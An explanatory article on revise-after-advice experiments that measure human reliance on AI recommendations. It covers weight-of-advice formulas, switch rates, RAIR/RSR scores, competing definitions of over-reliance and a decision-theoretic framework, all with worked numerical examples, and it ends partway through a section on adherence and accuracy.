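# Revise-after-advice experiments: measuring how people use AI recommendations, and why the method fails in multi-step decisions

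## How the experiment works

A revise-after-advice experiment measures how people use recommendations from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A person answers a question, sees what the AI recommends, and then gives a final answer. Researchers use the difference between the two answers to measure reliance, meaning how often, or how far, the person follows the AI when the two disagree. They also use the answers to test whether the person and the AI together do better than either alone, which is often the hope behind giving someone an AI assistant.

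The method began in psychology in the 1990s as a way to study advice between people. It suits standalone questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or how far apart two cities are. In many real decisions, however, one choice affects the next. A doctor who adjusts a treatment today changes the condition of the patient she will see tomorrow. In tasks like this, comparing a person's answers before and after advice no longer measures what researchers want it to measure.

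### One trial

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran a recent and fairly typical version of the experiment. They studied how people respond to several AI advisors at once, but a trial has the same structure with only one. They recruited participants through Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site, kept 348 of them after exclusions, and asked each to judge 50 cases. Some participants predicted whether a person in the United States earned more or less than US$50,000 a year. Others predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Every question had two possible answers, and the researchers already had the correct one.

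In the income task, the participant sees a profile with seven facts about a person: gender, age, education, marital status, occupation, type of work and weekly hours. They give an initial answer by predicting "above" or "below" and rating their confidence from 0 (not at all confident) to 6 (very confident). They then see the AI's prediction with a short written explanation, and have to pick out the features the explanation highlighted, which shows that they have read it. Finally, they predict and rate their confidence again. This final answer ends the trial.

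Suppose the participant first answers "below" with confidence 3. The AI recommends "above", giving the person's education and long hours as reasons, and the participant switches to "above" with confidence 4. The researchers then have two answers, two confidence ratings, one recommendation and the correct answer. They base nearly all their conclusions about reliance on records like this.

Participants rate their confidence because a two-way question misses small changes in opinion. A participant who stays with "below" but whose confidence drops from 5 to 2 has taken some account of the AI's advice, and the answers alone would not show it. Chang (2014), in *Is It Best to Have It All*, distinguishes such choice tasks from judgement tasks, in which people estimate a quantity, and repeats an earlier suggestion that researchers who use choice tasks should combine the change of answer with the change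 in confidence. Confidence ratings are less necessary in judgement tasks because the size of the change in the estimate is itself informative. For example, someone who guesses 400 kilometres and hears 600 from the AI can settle on 450.

Each AI advisor in this study was a decision tree, a branching set of rules learnt from data. Tsuchiya and Baba deliberately used only trees that got exactly 35 of the 50 test cases right, and they chose tasks on which people working alone get 60 to 70 per cent right, so that advisor and participant were roughly equal in accuracy. The method works only if both make mistakes, because otherwise participants would either never be right to reject the advice or have nothing to gain from it. A language model, GPT-4o, put the three features that contributed most to each prediction into plain sentences. In the conditions with three or five AIs, participants see the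 predictions one after another, each with its own reading check.

Participants first completed a tutorial and a quiz, including a question about whether they could change their prediction after the AI's advice. Only those who answered every question correctly continued. They then did three practice cases and were shown the correct answers afterwards. After the 50 real cases, they filled out a questionnaire about their impressions of the AI. The session took about 50 minutes.

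In laboratory research on advice, participants commonly earn more if they answer better. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, which covers 143 studies from 2006 to 2020, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) observe that a performance-dependent payment straight after the experiment is often the only consequence a participant faces. Tsuchiya and Baba instead paid US$5.50 for completing the session. Under that arrangement, participants lose no money by copying the AI to finish sooner or by repeating their first answer without thinking, so some of what looks like reliance, or its absence, may be haste. To guard against this, the researchers used attention checks and removed people who failed the checks and rushed, or who pressed the same option repeatedly. Paying for accuracy addresses the problem more directly, but if only the final answer earns money,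 participants have little reason to take care over the first.

### From human advisors to AI

Tsuchiya and Baba identify their procedure as the judge-advisor system, which the psychologists Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. The "judge" is the person who makes the decision and answers for it, while the advisor gives an opinion but has no vote. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, Sniezek and Buckley thought that existing research missed most real advice. Studies of group decisions looked at equals who settle a question together, and studies of individual decisions left other people out. Neither covered a patient who consults a doctor or a manager who listens to her staff. Sniezek and Buckley kept the unequal roles but separated the advice from the rest of the social exchange, so that researchers could see how the advice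 itself affects a decision.

Strictly, the term "judge-advisor system" describes the roles in an experiment, not the order of events. Chang notes that judges usually make an initial decision before they receive advice, but that in some studies they get no chance to. The revise-after-advice protocol is therefore the most common form of the judge-advisor system, though many papers treat the two terms as synonyms.

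The protocol spread quickly in advice research. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, used it to infer how much weight people gave to an advisor's opinion, and found that they tended to give more to their own. It had become the standard procedure for behavioural work in the studies that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed, about four fifths of which used laboratory experiments. The typical participant was a student or layperson who answered quantitative questions within minutes, with advice from an anonymous stranger they would not deal with again. Most participants were given advice without choosing to receive it. The review also covers a smaller body of field research on managers and chief executives, who pick their own advisors, usually know them, and may take months over a decision. Much of the workplace use of AI looks more like the situation of these managers and executives.

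The experiment needed little redesign to test AI advice instead of human advice. Treffenstädt complains that many judge-advisor studies had already reduced the advisor to a series of computer-generated numbers or to answers left over from earlier participants. Research on advice from machines is also older than the present interest in AI. Treffenstädt cites work from 1995, the same year as Sniezek and Buckley's paper, in which people gave too little weight to statistical forecasts that were better than their own, even when they got feedback on the outcomes. By contrast, the six experiments in *Algorithm appreciation*, from 2019, found that laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. From about 2020, researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, took up the design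 in earnest for advice from machine-learning systems. Tsuchiya and Baba now describe it as a classic framework that their field has widely adopted.

### What the first answer is for

Only the final answer has any practical effect. Researchers ask for the initial answer to record what the person would have decided on the same case without the AI. They ask for it before showing the advice because they can't observe an unaided decision afterward. Treffenstädt calls the initial answer an "uninfluenced initial opinion".

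Researchers can then sort the cases by whether the person's initial answer matched the AI's. When it did, researchers can't infer anything about reliance from a matching final answer, because the person had already reached that answer alone. When the two differed, the person had to either switch to the AI's answer or keep their own. Most measures of reliance are based on the cases where the two answers initially differed.

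In the concurrent protocol, the advice appears together with the problem and the person answers once, so there is no record of what they would have answered alone. This is quicker, and closer to how much real software works, where the recommendation is on the screen before the user has formed a view. But it makes agreement between person and AI hard to interpret. If a participant is right in 65 per cent of two-way cases, an AI is right in 70 per cent, and their errors are independent, both will be right in 45.5 per cent of cases and both wrong in 10.5 per cent. A participant who ignores the AI completely will therefore still agree with it in 56 per cent of cases, and more often if the same cases are hard for both. An agreement rate of 80 per cent in a concurrent experiment includes cases where people followed the advice and cases where they would have given the same answer without it, and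 researchers cannot separate the two from a single answer.

Researchers who use the concurrent protocol therefore usually add a comparison without AI. They may randomly assign some participants to a group that sees the same cases without advice, or have the same participants alternate between blocks of cases with and without it. A separate no-AI group has an advantage over the initial answer, because its members make ordinary unaided decisions and have no advice to wait for. However, it gives researchers only an average. If the unaided group gets 64 of every 100 cases right and the group with AI gets 70, the AI may have corrected six errors and caused none, or it may have corrected twenty and turned fourteen right answers into wrong ones. The averages would be the same in both cases.

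Some experiments compare the designs directly. In a master's thesis on financial decisions, Joaquin (2023) compared people who received algorithmic advice before deciding, after an initial decision, or not at all. This kind of comparison can show whether asking for a first answer itself changes what people do, and in Joaquin's data the timing of the advice made a difference.

The protocol assumes that people make their initial decision as they would without AI. This assumption is weak because participants know that they will receive advice and can then change their answer. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, they had to pass a quiz on both points before they could begin. The initial answer is good evidence of what someone thought before seeing the advice on that case, but researchers need separate evidence that the person would have given the same answer if it had been their only one.

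### Trust, reliance and "sequential"

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat trust as a psychological state in which someone is willing to be vulnerable because they expect the other party to act well. Reliance refers to behaviour, specifically whether the person takes the AI's answer. Trust makes reliance more likely, but people also follow a system to save time, reduce their workload, avoid a risk or find out what it can do. Someone 45 minutes into a dull session may accept every recommendation while thinking poorly of the AI. Another person may think highly of it but keep their own verdict on a defendant because they do not want to leave such a matter to a machine.

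The revise-after-advice protocol measures reliance. To learn about trust, researchers have to ask participants, and many do so in a questionnaire at the end. The labels on questionnaire items can mislead. Tsuchiya and Baba put six items under the heading of reliance and conformity, including whether the AI seemed more intelligent than the participant and whether it seemed pushy. In their replies, participants report their impressions. These may help explain why someone switched answers, but researchers can detect the switch only by comparing the answers given before and after the advice.

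The word "sequential" causes worse confusion because two groups of researchers use it differently. In papers on AI advice, the "sequential paradigm" is often the revise-after-advice protocol, in which participants answer, see the advice, and then answer again. In decision theory and machine learning, a sequential decision problem is one in which each choice affects the situations that follow and the result depends on the whole series of choices. An experiment can be sequential in the first sense but not the second. Participants saw the 50 income profiles one after another, for example, but their decisions about one profile did not affect which profile came next. Tsuchiya and Baba also use "sequentially" in a third sense, to mean that the predictions from their several AIs did not all appear at once. It is safer to drop the word and use "revise-after-advice protocol" for the order of events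 within a trial and "multi-step task" for a task in which one choice shapes the next situation.

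## Measuring how far people move towards the advice

When the answer is a number, researchers usually measure reliance by the weight of advice. This is the share of the distance from the initial answer to the advice that the final answer covers:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a participant first estimates 40, the AI recommends 60, and the participant settles on 50. They moved 10 of a possible 20, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if they had stayed at 40 and 1 if they had moved to 60. The formula also works when the advice is lower than the initial answer, because both differences are then negative. Since the result is a share, researchers can average it over questions with different units, such as kilometres, dates and prices.

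### Where the formula breaks down

If the advice equals the initial answer, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. If the two are close, a small change of mind unrelated to the AI can produce a very large weight, and one such case can distort the average for a whole group. Suppose the initial answer is 40 and the advice is 41. If the participant thinks again and says 45, the weight is 5. If they say 38, it is −2. With advice of 60, the same two final answers would give weights of 0.25 and −0.1.

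Weights can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when the gap is wide. A participant who starts at 40, sees advice of 60 and answers 65 has overshot the advice, with a weight of 1.25, perhaps because they took it as a hint that the true figure is higher than they thought. A participant who answers 30 instead has moved away from the advice, with a weight of −0.5. They may distrust the AI, or may have remembered something relevant.

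Researchers exclude these cases or truncate them by setting negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024) did both in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*. They analysed a Norwegian television game show in which contestants estimate things like how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours, and can ask family and friends, celebrities, or viewers in their home town for advice. Contestants received advice on 147 estimates. The researchers dropped three of these because the advice matched the contestant's initial estimate. Of the remaining 144 weights, they raised four to 0 and lowered six to 1.

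Studies differ in how they treat final answers that lie outside the range between the initial answer and the advice. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* removed these cases, which were 3 per cent of the total. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* kept the overshoots and set them to 1. Both papers used a version of the formula that ignores plus and minus signs, so a move away from the advice looks the same as a move towards it unless the researchers remove it separately.

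These choices affect the average. For example, five participants might all start at 40, see advice of 60, and finish at 40, 50, 50, 65 and 30.

| Treatment | Weights that enter the average | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as they are | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.25, −0.5 | 0.35 |
| Truncate to between 0 and 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.40 |
| Exclude anything outside 0 to 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Ignore signs, then cap at 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.50 |

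Real data contain far fewer stray cases than this, so the differences are normally smaller. But truncation can produce an apparent effect when there is none. Suppose people ignore the advice and waver a little, so that half end at 35 and half at 45. Their true average weight is 0, but after truncation it is 0.125, because truncation counts moves away from the advice as 0.

### When the answer is a choice

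When answers are categorical, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, a participant can't move part of the way towards the advice. The nearest equivalent measure is the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the participant changed to the AI's answer. With only two options, the switch rate equals the average weight of advice, because each disagreement scores 1 if the participant switches and 0 if they don't. Cases of initial agreement are left out of the average because the weight of advice is undefined when the initial answer matches the advice.

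Some researchers instead report the agreement rate, which is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. This overstates the AI's influence because it also counts cases where the participant's initial answer already matched the AI's. The table below shows three imaginary participants who each judge 100 cases and never change an answer that matches the AI's.

| Participant | Initial agreements | Disagreements | Switches | Switch rate | Agreement rate |
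|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, harder task | 56 | 44 | 0 | 0% | 56% |
| B, harder task | 56 | 44 | 11 | 25% | 67% |
| C, easier task | 80 | 20 | 5 | 25% | 85% |

Participant A is the earlier example of someone who ignores the AI. B and C are equally willing to switch, but C's agreement rate is 18 points higher because C's task was easier, so C's first answers matched the AI's more often. Someone who compared only agreement rates would conclude that C relies on the AI more.

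The switch rate has weaknesses too. It is calculated only from disagreements, and C had just 20, so each extra switch would raise it by five percentage points. If there are three or more options, a participant may react to the advice by changing to an answer that neither they nor the AI had proposed, and this doesn't count as a switch.

Neither rate measures changes in confidence. One way to include them is to combine the answer and the confidence rating into a single scale. With the 0-to-6 ratings that Tsuchiya and Baba collected, "below" with confidence 5 becomes −5 and "above" with confidence 5 becomes +5. A participant who stays with "below" but drops from confidence 5 to 2 has moved three steps towards "above". Someone who goes from "below" at 3 to "above" at 4 has moved seven steps. The combined scale also measures increases in confidence among people who agreed with the AI from the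 start. However, it assumes that each step of confidence means the same amount, which is doubtful for ratings that people make up on the spot.

### How much weight people usually give

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). People moved 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the description of the advisor suggested it was poor, 37 per cent when the description was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested the advice was good. This information about the advisor was the only factor that independently predicted the overall weight.

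Psychologists call this pattern egocentric discounting because people give their own estimate more weight than the advisor's. The benchmark is a weight of 0.5, which means averaging the two estimates. Averaging is generally a good policy when both parties are equally accurate and make different errors. The true average weight may be lower than 0.39. Bailey and her co-authors found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the published record, and the common practice of setting negative weights to 0 also raises the figure.

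The average on the game show was higher, at 0.58. Løhre and Halkjelsvik offer several possible reasons, including the money at stake, the public setting and the fact that contestants asked for the advice. They had only 49 contestants and could not vary any of these conditions, so the cause is still unknown. The result suggests that 0.39 describes anonymous laboratory tasks better than people in general.

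The average weight also reveals little about what any one person did. If three people in ten adopt the advice completely and seven ignore it, the average is 0.3. It is also 0.3 if all ten move 30 per cent of the way. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes this problem for advice from machines. In many data sets the weights cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1, because people keep their own answer, average the two or adopt the advisor's. On the game show, contestants rejected the advice outright in 12 per cent of cases, adopted it in 22 per cent and came close to averaging in another 22 per cent. Rejection was much more common in the laboratory studies that Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite, at 25 to 60 per cent. If an AI raises the average weight, people who used to reject its advice may have started to use it, or people who used to compromise may have started to copy it.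 A researcher would need the full distribution to know which.

### Near and distant advice

The weight also depends on how far the advice is from the initial answer. In two of Yaniv's experiments, people estimated the dates of historical events and received advice that was near, intermediate or far. They gave near advice the most weight and far advice the least. For some years researchers treated this as a general rule.

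Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, objected that three broad categories would hide any change within a category. In six experiments covering the whole range of distances, they found that the weight peaked at intermediate distances and was low for both very near and far advice. It was low for very near advice mainly because people often kept their initial answer. A participant who has said 40 and sees 41 may regard the two as practically the same.

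Two explanations could explain why people give less weight to very distant advice. Social judgement theory, which comes from research on attitudes, predicts that people shift most in response to moderately different opinions and less in response to extreme ones. The alternative is that more distant advice always moves people further, but by less and less for each extra unit of distance. Schultze and colleagues found that the absolute movement kept growing with distance, which fits the second explanation. With made-up numbers, someone might move 8 when the advice is 20 away and 25 when it is 100 away. The weight falls from 0.4 to 0.25, although the person moves about three times as far.

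When researchers compare two AI systems, or an AI and a person, one advisor's recommendations may lie further from participants' initial answers. The weights can then differ even if participants regard both advisors in the same way, so researchers need to match the distances or adjust for them.

The closer the advice was to people's first estimate, the more it also raised their confidence in their final answer. The standard measure, weight of advice, is weakest where advice reassures people most. A participant who says 40, sees advice of 41 and stays at 40 with more confidence has been influenced, but their weight of advice is 0. If the advice is exactly 40, the researcher excludes the case.

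### Is it a stable trait?

Statisticians call a measure reliable if people who score high on some of its questions also tend to score high on the others. *Assimilation to External Cues*, by Rebholz, Röseler and Groß, used open data from three published experiments with 344 participants in total to compare the reliability of advice taking with that of two similar effects, anchoring and hindsight bias. Anchoring occurs when an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Hindsight bias occurs when knowing the right answer distorts people's memory of what they had guessed. Reliability was high for advice taking, moderate for hindsight bias and absent for anchoring. The experiments differed in their tasks and scoring methods, but according to the paper, such differences alone cannot explain the gap in reliability.

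This consistency makes the measure useful for comparing individuals. The measure may not capture trust in the advisor, however, since a person who habitually splits the difference, whatever the source, will also score very consistently. The consistency also doesn't carry over to experiments in which each participant meets a given advisor only once or twice.

### One experiment, two sets of figures

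Researchers can also use regression to estimate the single weight that best predicts the final answers across many trials. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reported both measures for the same participants, and the two differed greatly.

The 69 participants played city managers forecasting quantities such as the number of applications to a municipal grant programme. They made a forecast, saw a recommendation and forecast again. The initial forecast counted for a quarter of the score, which gave participants some reason to take it seriously. The recommendation was labelled as coming from enterprise AI (the city's own decision-support system), personal AI (an outside assistant) or a human expert. In fact, the researchers had fixed all the numbers in advance. Each participant completed two rounds with each source alone.

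| Source | Fitted weight (95% interval) | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

Participants give more weight to the advice than to their own forecasts when measured by the fitted weights, but less when measured by the average weight of advice. The enterprise AI has the most influence by the first measure and the least by the second.

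This comes mainly from how much each round counts, and very little from the treatment of odd cases. The researchers tried several minimum gaps, with and without truncation, and no average changed by more than 0.03. The ordinary average counts every round equally, while least-squares regression, which minimises the squared prediction errors, gives each round an influence proportional to the square of the gap between initial forecast and advice. For example, a participant might not move in a round where the gap is 10, giving a weight of 0, and then move 70 in a round where the gap is 100, giving a weight of 0.7. The ordinary average is 0.35. The fitted weight is (10 × 0 + 100 × 70) ÷ (10² + 100²), or about 0.69, because the second round counts a hundred times as much as the first.

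Participants in this experiment must therefore have moved a larger share of the way towards the advice when it was far from their initial estimate. Studies usually find the opposite, but each source had only two tasks, and the widest gaps may have come from tasks on which people knew they were guessing. Neither column supports a ranking of the sources, because the intervals for the fitted weights overlap heavily, none of the differences in weight of advice is statistically significant, and each source appeared with different tasks in a fixed order.

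The average weight of advice describes how people respond in a typical round, while the fitted weight is more useful for predicting final forecasts when large errors matter most. A paper that reports only one should specify which.

Regression also works with two advisors at once, which the simple ratio does not. If someone starts at 40, sees recommendations of 50 and 60, and answers 50, they have moved all the way to the first and halfway to the second, so the two ratios add up to 1.5. When Liu and Sinchaisri showed both AI recommendations together, the fitted weights were 0.35 for the initial forecast, 0.37 for the enterprise AI and 0.28 for the personal AI.

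The weight people leave on their initial forecast can keep their final forecast wrong even when the errors in the advice cancel out. In a later part of the experiment, the researchers sometimes set the enterprise AI's recommendation to offset the personal AI's error. If the true figure was 500 and the personal AI said 550, the enterprise AI said 450. Anyone who averaged the two would be right. But a participant who started at 560 and used the fitted weights would end at 516.5. Their own error of 60, at a weight of 0.35, would add 21, and the greater weight on the enterprise AI than on the personal AI would subtract only 4.5. Final forecasts were off by an average of 24.9 with this adjustment and 30.3 without it, but the difference could have been due to chance.

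All these weights apply to advice that people have seen. In another part of the experiment, participants had to type a code within a time limit to reveal the personal AI's recommendation. They obtained it in 51 per cent of rounds when the code had four characters, and in 20 per cent when the code had ten characters and the time limit was shortest. Twenty of the 69 participants did not obtain it in any of their ten rounds. Outside the laboratory, people often have to open an assistant and ask, so an AI may have little influence overall even if those who consult it follow its advice closely.

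### Regression weights as a repair

Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose that researchers replace the ratio with a regression that also allows for differences between people. In an earlier poster with the same co-authors, Rebholz (2023) set out the basic model:

final answer = w × advice + (1 − w) × initial answer + error

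Here w is the weight, which is an overall average plus an adjustment for each person and each question. This is what "mixed-effects" refers to. The regression differs from the ratio mainly in having an error term. The ratio counts the whole difference between the two answers as an effect of the advice, including any random wavering, which the regression puts in the error term instead. Cases in which the advice equals the initial answer also no longer cause trouble, because they don't affect the estimate of w.

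Researchers can then test whether w varies with the source of the advice or the person's expertise. Rebholz reanalysed one experiment from *Algorithm appreciation* and found, as in the original study, that laypeople gave more weight to an algorithm than to a human advisor. Experts gave less weight to advice in general and did not distinguish between the two. In *Time for an update*, Schreiner et al. (2024) plan to use the same kind of model to study how people change their beliefs in response to scientific evidence.

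The method does not remove the effects of distance. If people give different weights to near and far advice and the model leaves this out, the estimate will still lean towards the cases with large gaps, as it did in the city-manager experiment. A researcher can add distance to the model, but separating its effect from differences between people requires many answers from each participant. Liu and Sinchaisri had two rounds per source, too few to estimate a weight for each person, so they fitted one weight for everybody.

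## Judging whether a revision was right

The weight of advice and the switch rate measure how far people follow an AI, whether or not its advice is correct. To judge whether people were right to revise, researchers also need to know the correct answer. They can then sort cases by whether the initial answer, the AI's advice, and the final answer were each correct.

In a hypothetical yes-or-no task of 100 cases, the person's first answers are right 60 times and the AI's answers are right 75 times. The person keeps their answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

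| Before any revision | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 28 |

The person and the AI disagree in 35 cases. With hindsight, the person should have switched in 25 of them and kept their own answer in 10. They switched in 15 of the 25 and in 3 of the 10.

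### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues proposed two scores for these disagreements in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong initial answers that the person corrected when the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right initial answers that the person kept when the AI was wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces these definitions.

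RAIR = wrong initial answers corrected ÷ cases where only the AI was right = 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6

RSR = right initial answers kept ÷ cases where only the person was right = 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7

Someone who always makes the right choice scores 1 on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who copies every recommendation has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who ignores the AI has the reverse. Like the switch rate, both scores exclude cases where the person initially agreed with the AI.

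Neither score means much without the other. A person who switches in a random 40 per cent of disagreements, without thinking about the advice, will have a RAIR of about 0.4 and an RSR of about 0.6. In a two-option task, random switching gives scores that add up to about 1, however often the person switches. The participant in the example has a total of 1.3. The extra 0.3 is the difference between how often they accepted right advice (60 per cent) and how often they accepted wrong advice (30 per cent), so they had some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

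The scores also don't show how common each kind of disagreement is. In the example, the number of right final answers is 50 + 25 × RAIR + 10 × RSR, so raising RAIR by 0.1 adds 2.5 right answers, while raising RSR by the same amount adds one. If the person had copied the AI every time, their RAIR would have been 1 and their RSR 0. Those scores look lopsided next to 0.6 and 0.7, but the person would have got 75 cases right instead of 72.

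RSR is also often imprecise, because the more accurate the AI is, the fewer chances people have to resist wrong advice. Here it depends on ten cases, so a single decision changes it by 0.1. When a question has three or more options, the person and the AI may disagree and both be wrong, and those disagreements count towards neither score.

### What counts as over-reliance

Researchers still disagree about which of these cases are failures of reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most published between 2023 and 2025, and found three ways of labelling the same behaviour. Ten experiments used what the review calls the traditional view, which compares only the AI's advice with the final answer. Another ten used the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues introduced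 in 2023 to study how far technology sways people for better or worse.

| Initial answer | AI | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
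| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

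In the first row, a person makes a mistake, sees the AI make the same one, and keeps their answer. This counts as over-reliance in the traditional view, although the person would have been wrong without the AI. In the fourth row, the person uses good advice to correct an error. The term for this in the dominance view is "beneficial over-reliance", though most people would call it a success.

These labels can give very different figures for the same participant. The person in the 100-case example ended with the wrong answer in 18 of the 25 cases where the AI was wrong, which on the traditional view could be reported as 72 per cent over-reliance. Leaving out the 15 shared mistakes gives 3 of 10, or 30 per cent. Raees and Papangelis also give a formula that divides harmful switches by all disagreements, which gives 3 of 35, or 9 per cent.

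The experiments in the review also differ in what they report. Sixteen gave the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen a measure of over-reliance and only eight a measure of under-reliance. Ten gave RAIR and nine gave RSR. Readers can't safely compare over-reliance rates across these papers without checking how each one calculated them. If researchers published the counts in the first table, readers could calculate whichever measure they wanted.

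### When the better bet turns out wrong

All these labels depend on whether the AI turned out to be right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that a good decision can have a bad result. Suppose that on some type of case the AI is right nine times in ten and the person six times in ten. The person follows the AI, and this time it is wrong. A researcher who scores by outcomes records this as over-reliance, even though following the AI gave the person a better chance of being right and they should do the same next time.

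The objection also applies to whole experiments. Suppose the person in the 100-case example cannot tell which disagreements the AI is right about. The AI is right in 25 of the 35, so their best strategy is to follow it every time. This would give them an RSR of 0, the worst possible score, although they could not have done better with what they knew.

Guo and colleagues also point to a contradiction in earlier research. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to follow the AI too little. Yet when researchers sort the errors, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance. The same contradiction appears in the example, where 18 of the 28 wrong final answers match wrong advice and only 10 come from rejecting right advice. This suggests that the person followed the AI too much, even though they would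 have done better by following it every time.

Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance, without reference to who was right, as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. In the example this is 18 ÷ 35, or 0.51. For two-option questions, reliance equals the switch rate. They then ask how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would choose the AI's answer. Following the AI more often than that is over-reliance, and following it less often is under-reliance.

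### Separating the two sources of loss

A person can lose points by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it at the right rate but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate these two kinds of loss by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the AI are each to be right in each kind of case.

Suppose that some of the case files in the example are complete and others have gaps, and that the person can see which are which. Of the 35 disagreements, 20 involve complete files, and the AI is right in all of them. The other 15 involve files with gaps, and the AI is right in 5 of those and the person in 10.

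1. The baseline is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or never following it. Here it is 75 right answers, from always following the AI.
2. The benchmark is the score of the ideal decision-maker, who follows the AI on complete files and keeps the person's answer on the rest. They get 20 and 10 of the disagreements right, which with the 50 shared right answers makes 80. They follow the AI in 20 of 35 disagreements, so the appropriate level of reliance is 57 per cent.
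3. The next score is for an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, which is 18 times. They use all 18 on complete files and lose the other two. Their total is 50 + 18 + 10, or 78.
4. The real person got 72.

The loss from relying on the AI too little is the difference between 80 and 78, or two cases. Guo and colleagues call the remaining six cases, from 78 down to 72, discrimination loss, because the person failed to distinguish the cases where following the AI was the better choice. They divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is 5 here, giving 0.4 and 1.2. The total is above 1 because the person did worse than someone who always followed the AI.

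This breakdown suggests that encouraging the person to follow the AI more often would help little by itself, since they were only slightly below the appropriate level. Teaching them to check whether the file is complete could help much more. The ideal decision-maker would also have a RAIR of only 0.8, because they would reject the AI in five cases where it happened to be right, and scoring by outcomes counts those rejections as mistakes.

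Guo and colleagues measure loss in points because the same gap in reliance can be serious or trivial. If the person and the AI are both guessing, it makes no difference how often the person follows the AI.

They applied the method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in which people answered four-option questions from the American law school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw explanations in one of three formats. Explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much.

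The reanalysis partly supported this. Participants in all four conditions followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. But this lowered their scores very little, because an ideal decision-maker with the same level of reliance scored almost as well as one free to choose its own level. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues concluded that explanations should help people see where the AI is likely to fail, rather than make them more or less trusting in general.

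They also looked at an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019) on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from the participants' own answers. Telling people the AI's accuracy resulted in about the same reliance loss as highlighting words in the review, but a smaller discrimination loss.

These results depend on a benchmark that is hard to estimate. A researcher can't observe how often the AI is right about a particular hotel review, because the review appears only once or always has the same correct answer. If the researcher treats the observed results as the true probabilities, the ideal decision-maker in effect knows every answer. In the 100-case example, the benchmark would rise from 80 to 85, and the researcher would again count bad luck as bad judgement. Guo and colleagues used this method for their main results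 and called it an upper bound. They also grouped similar cases to get a lower bound, and reached the same conclusions.

The framework also covers only a choice between two answers, so it doesn't apply to people who settle on a number between their own estimate and the AI's. And it requires scoring each decision on its own, which is generally not possible in a multi-step task.

### Following more without judging better

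People can become more accurate with an AI without getting any better at spotting its mistakes. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, explain this with a model of the concurrent protocol. They use "adherence" for the agreement rate from the previous section. For a two-option task in which people can't tell right advice from wrong, their formula is:

expected accuracy = (1 − AI accuracy) + (2 × AI accuracy − 1) × adherence

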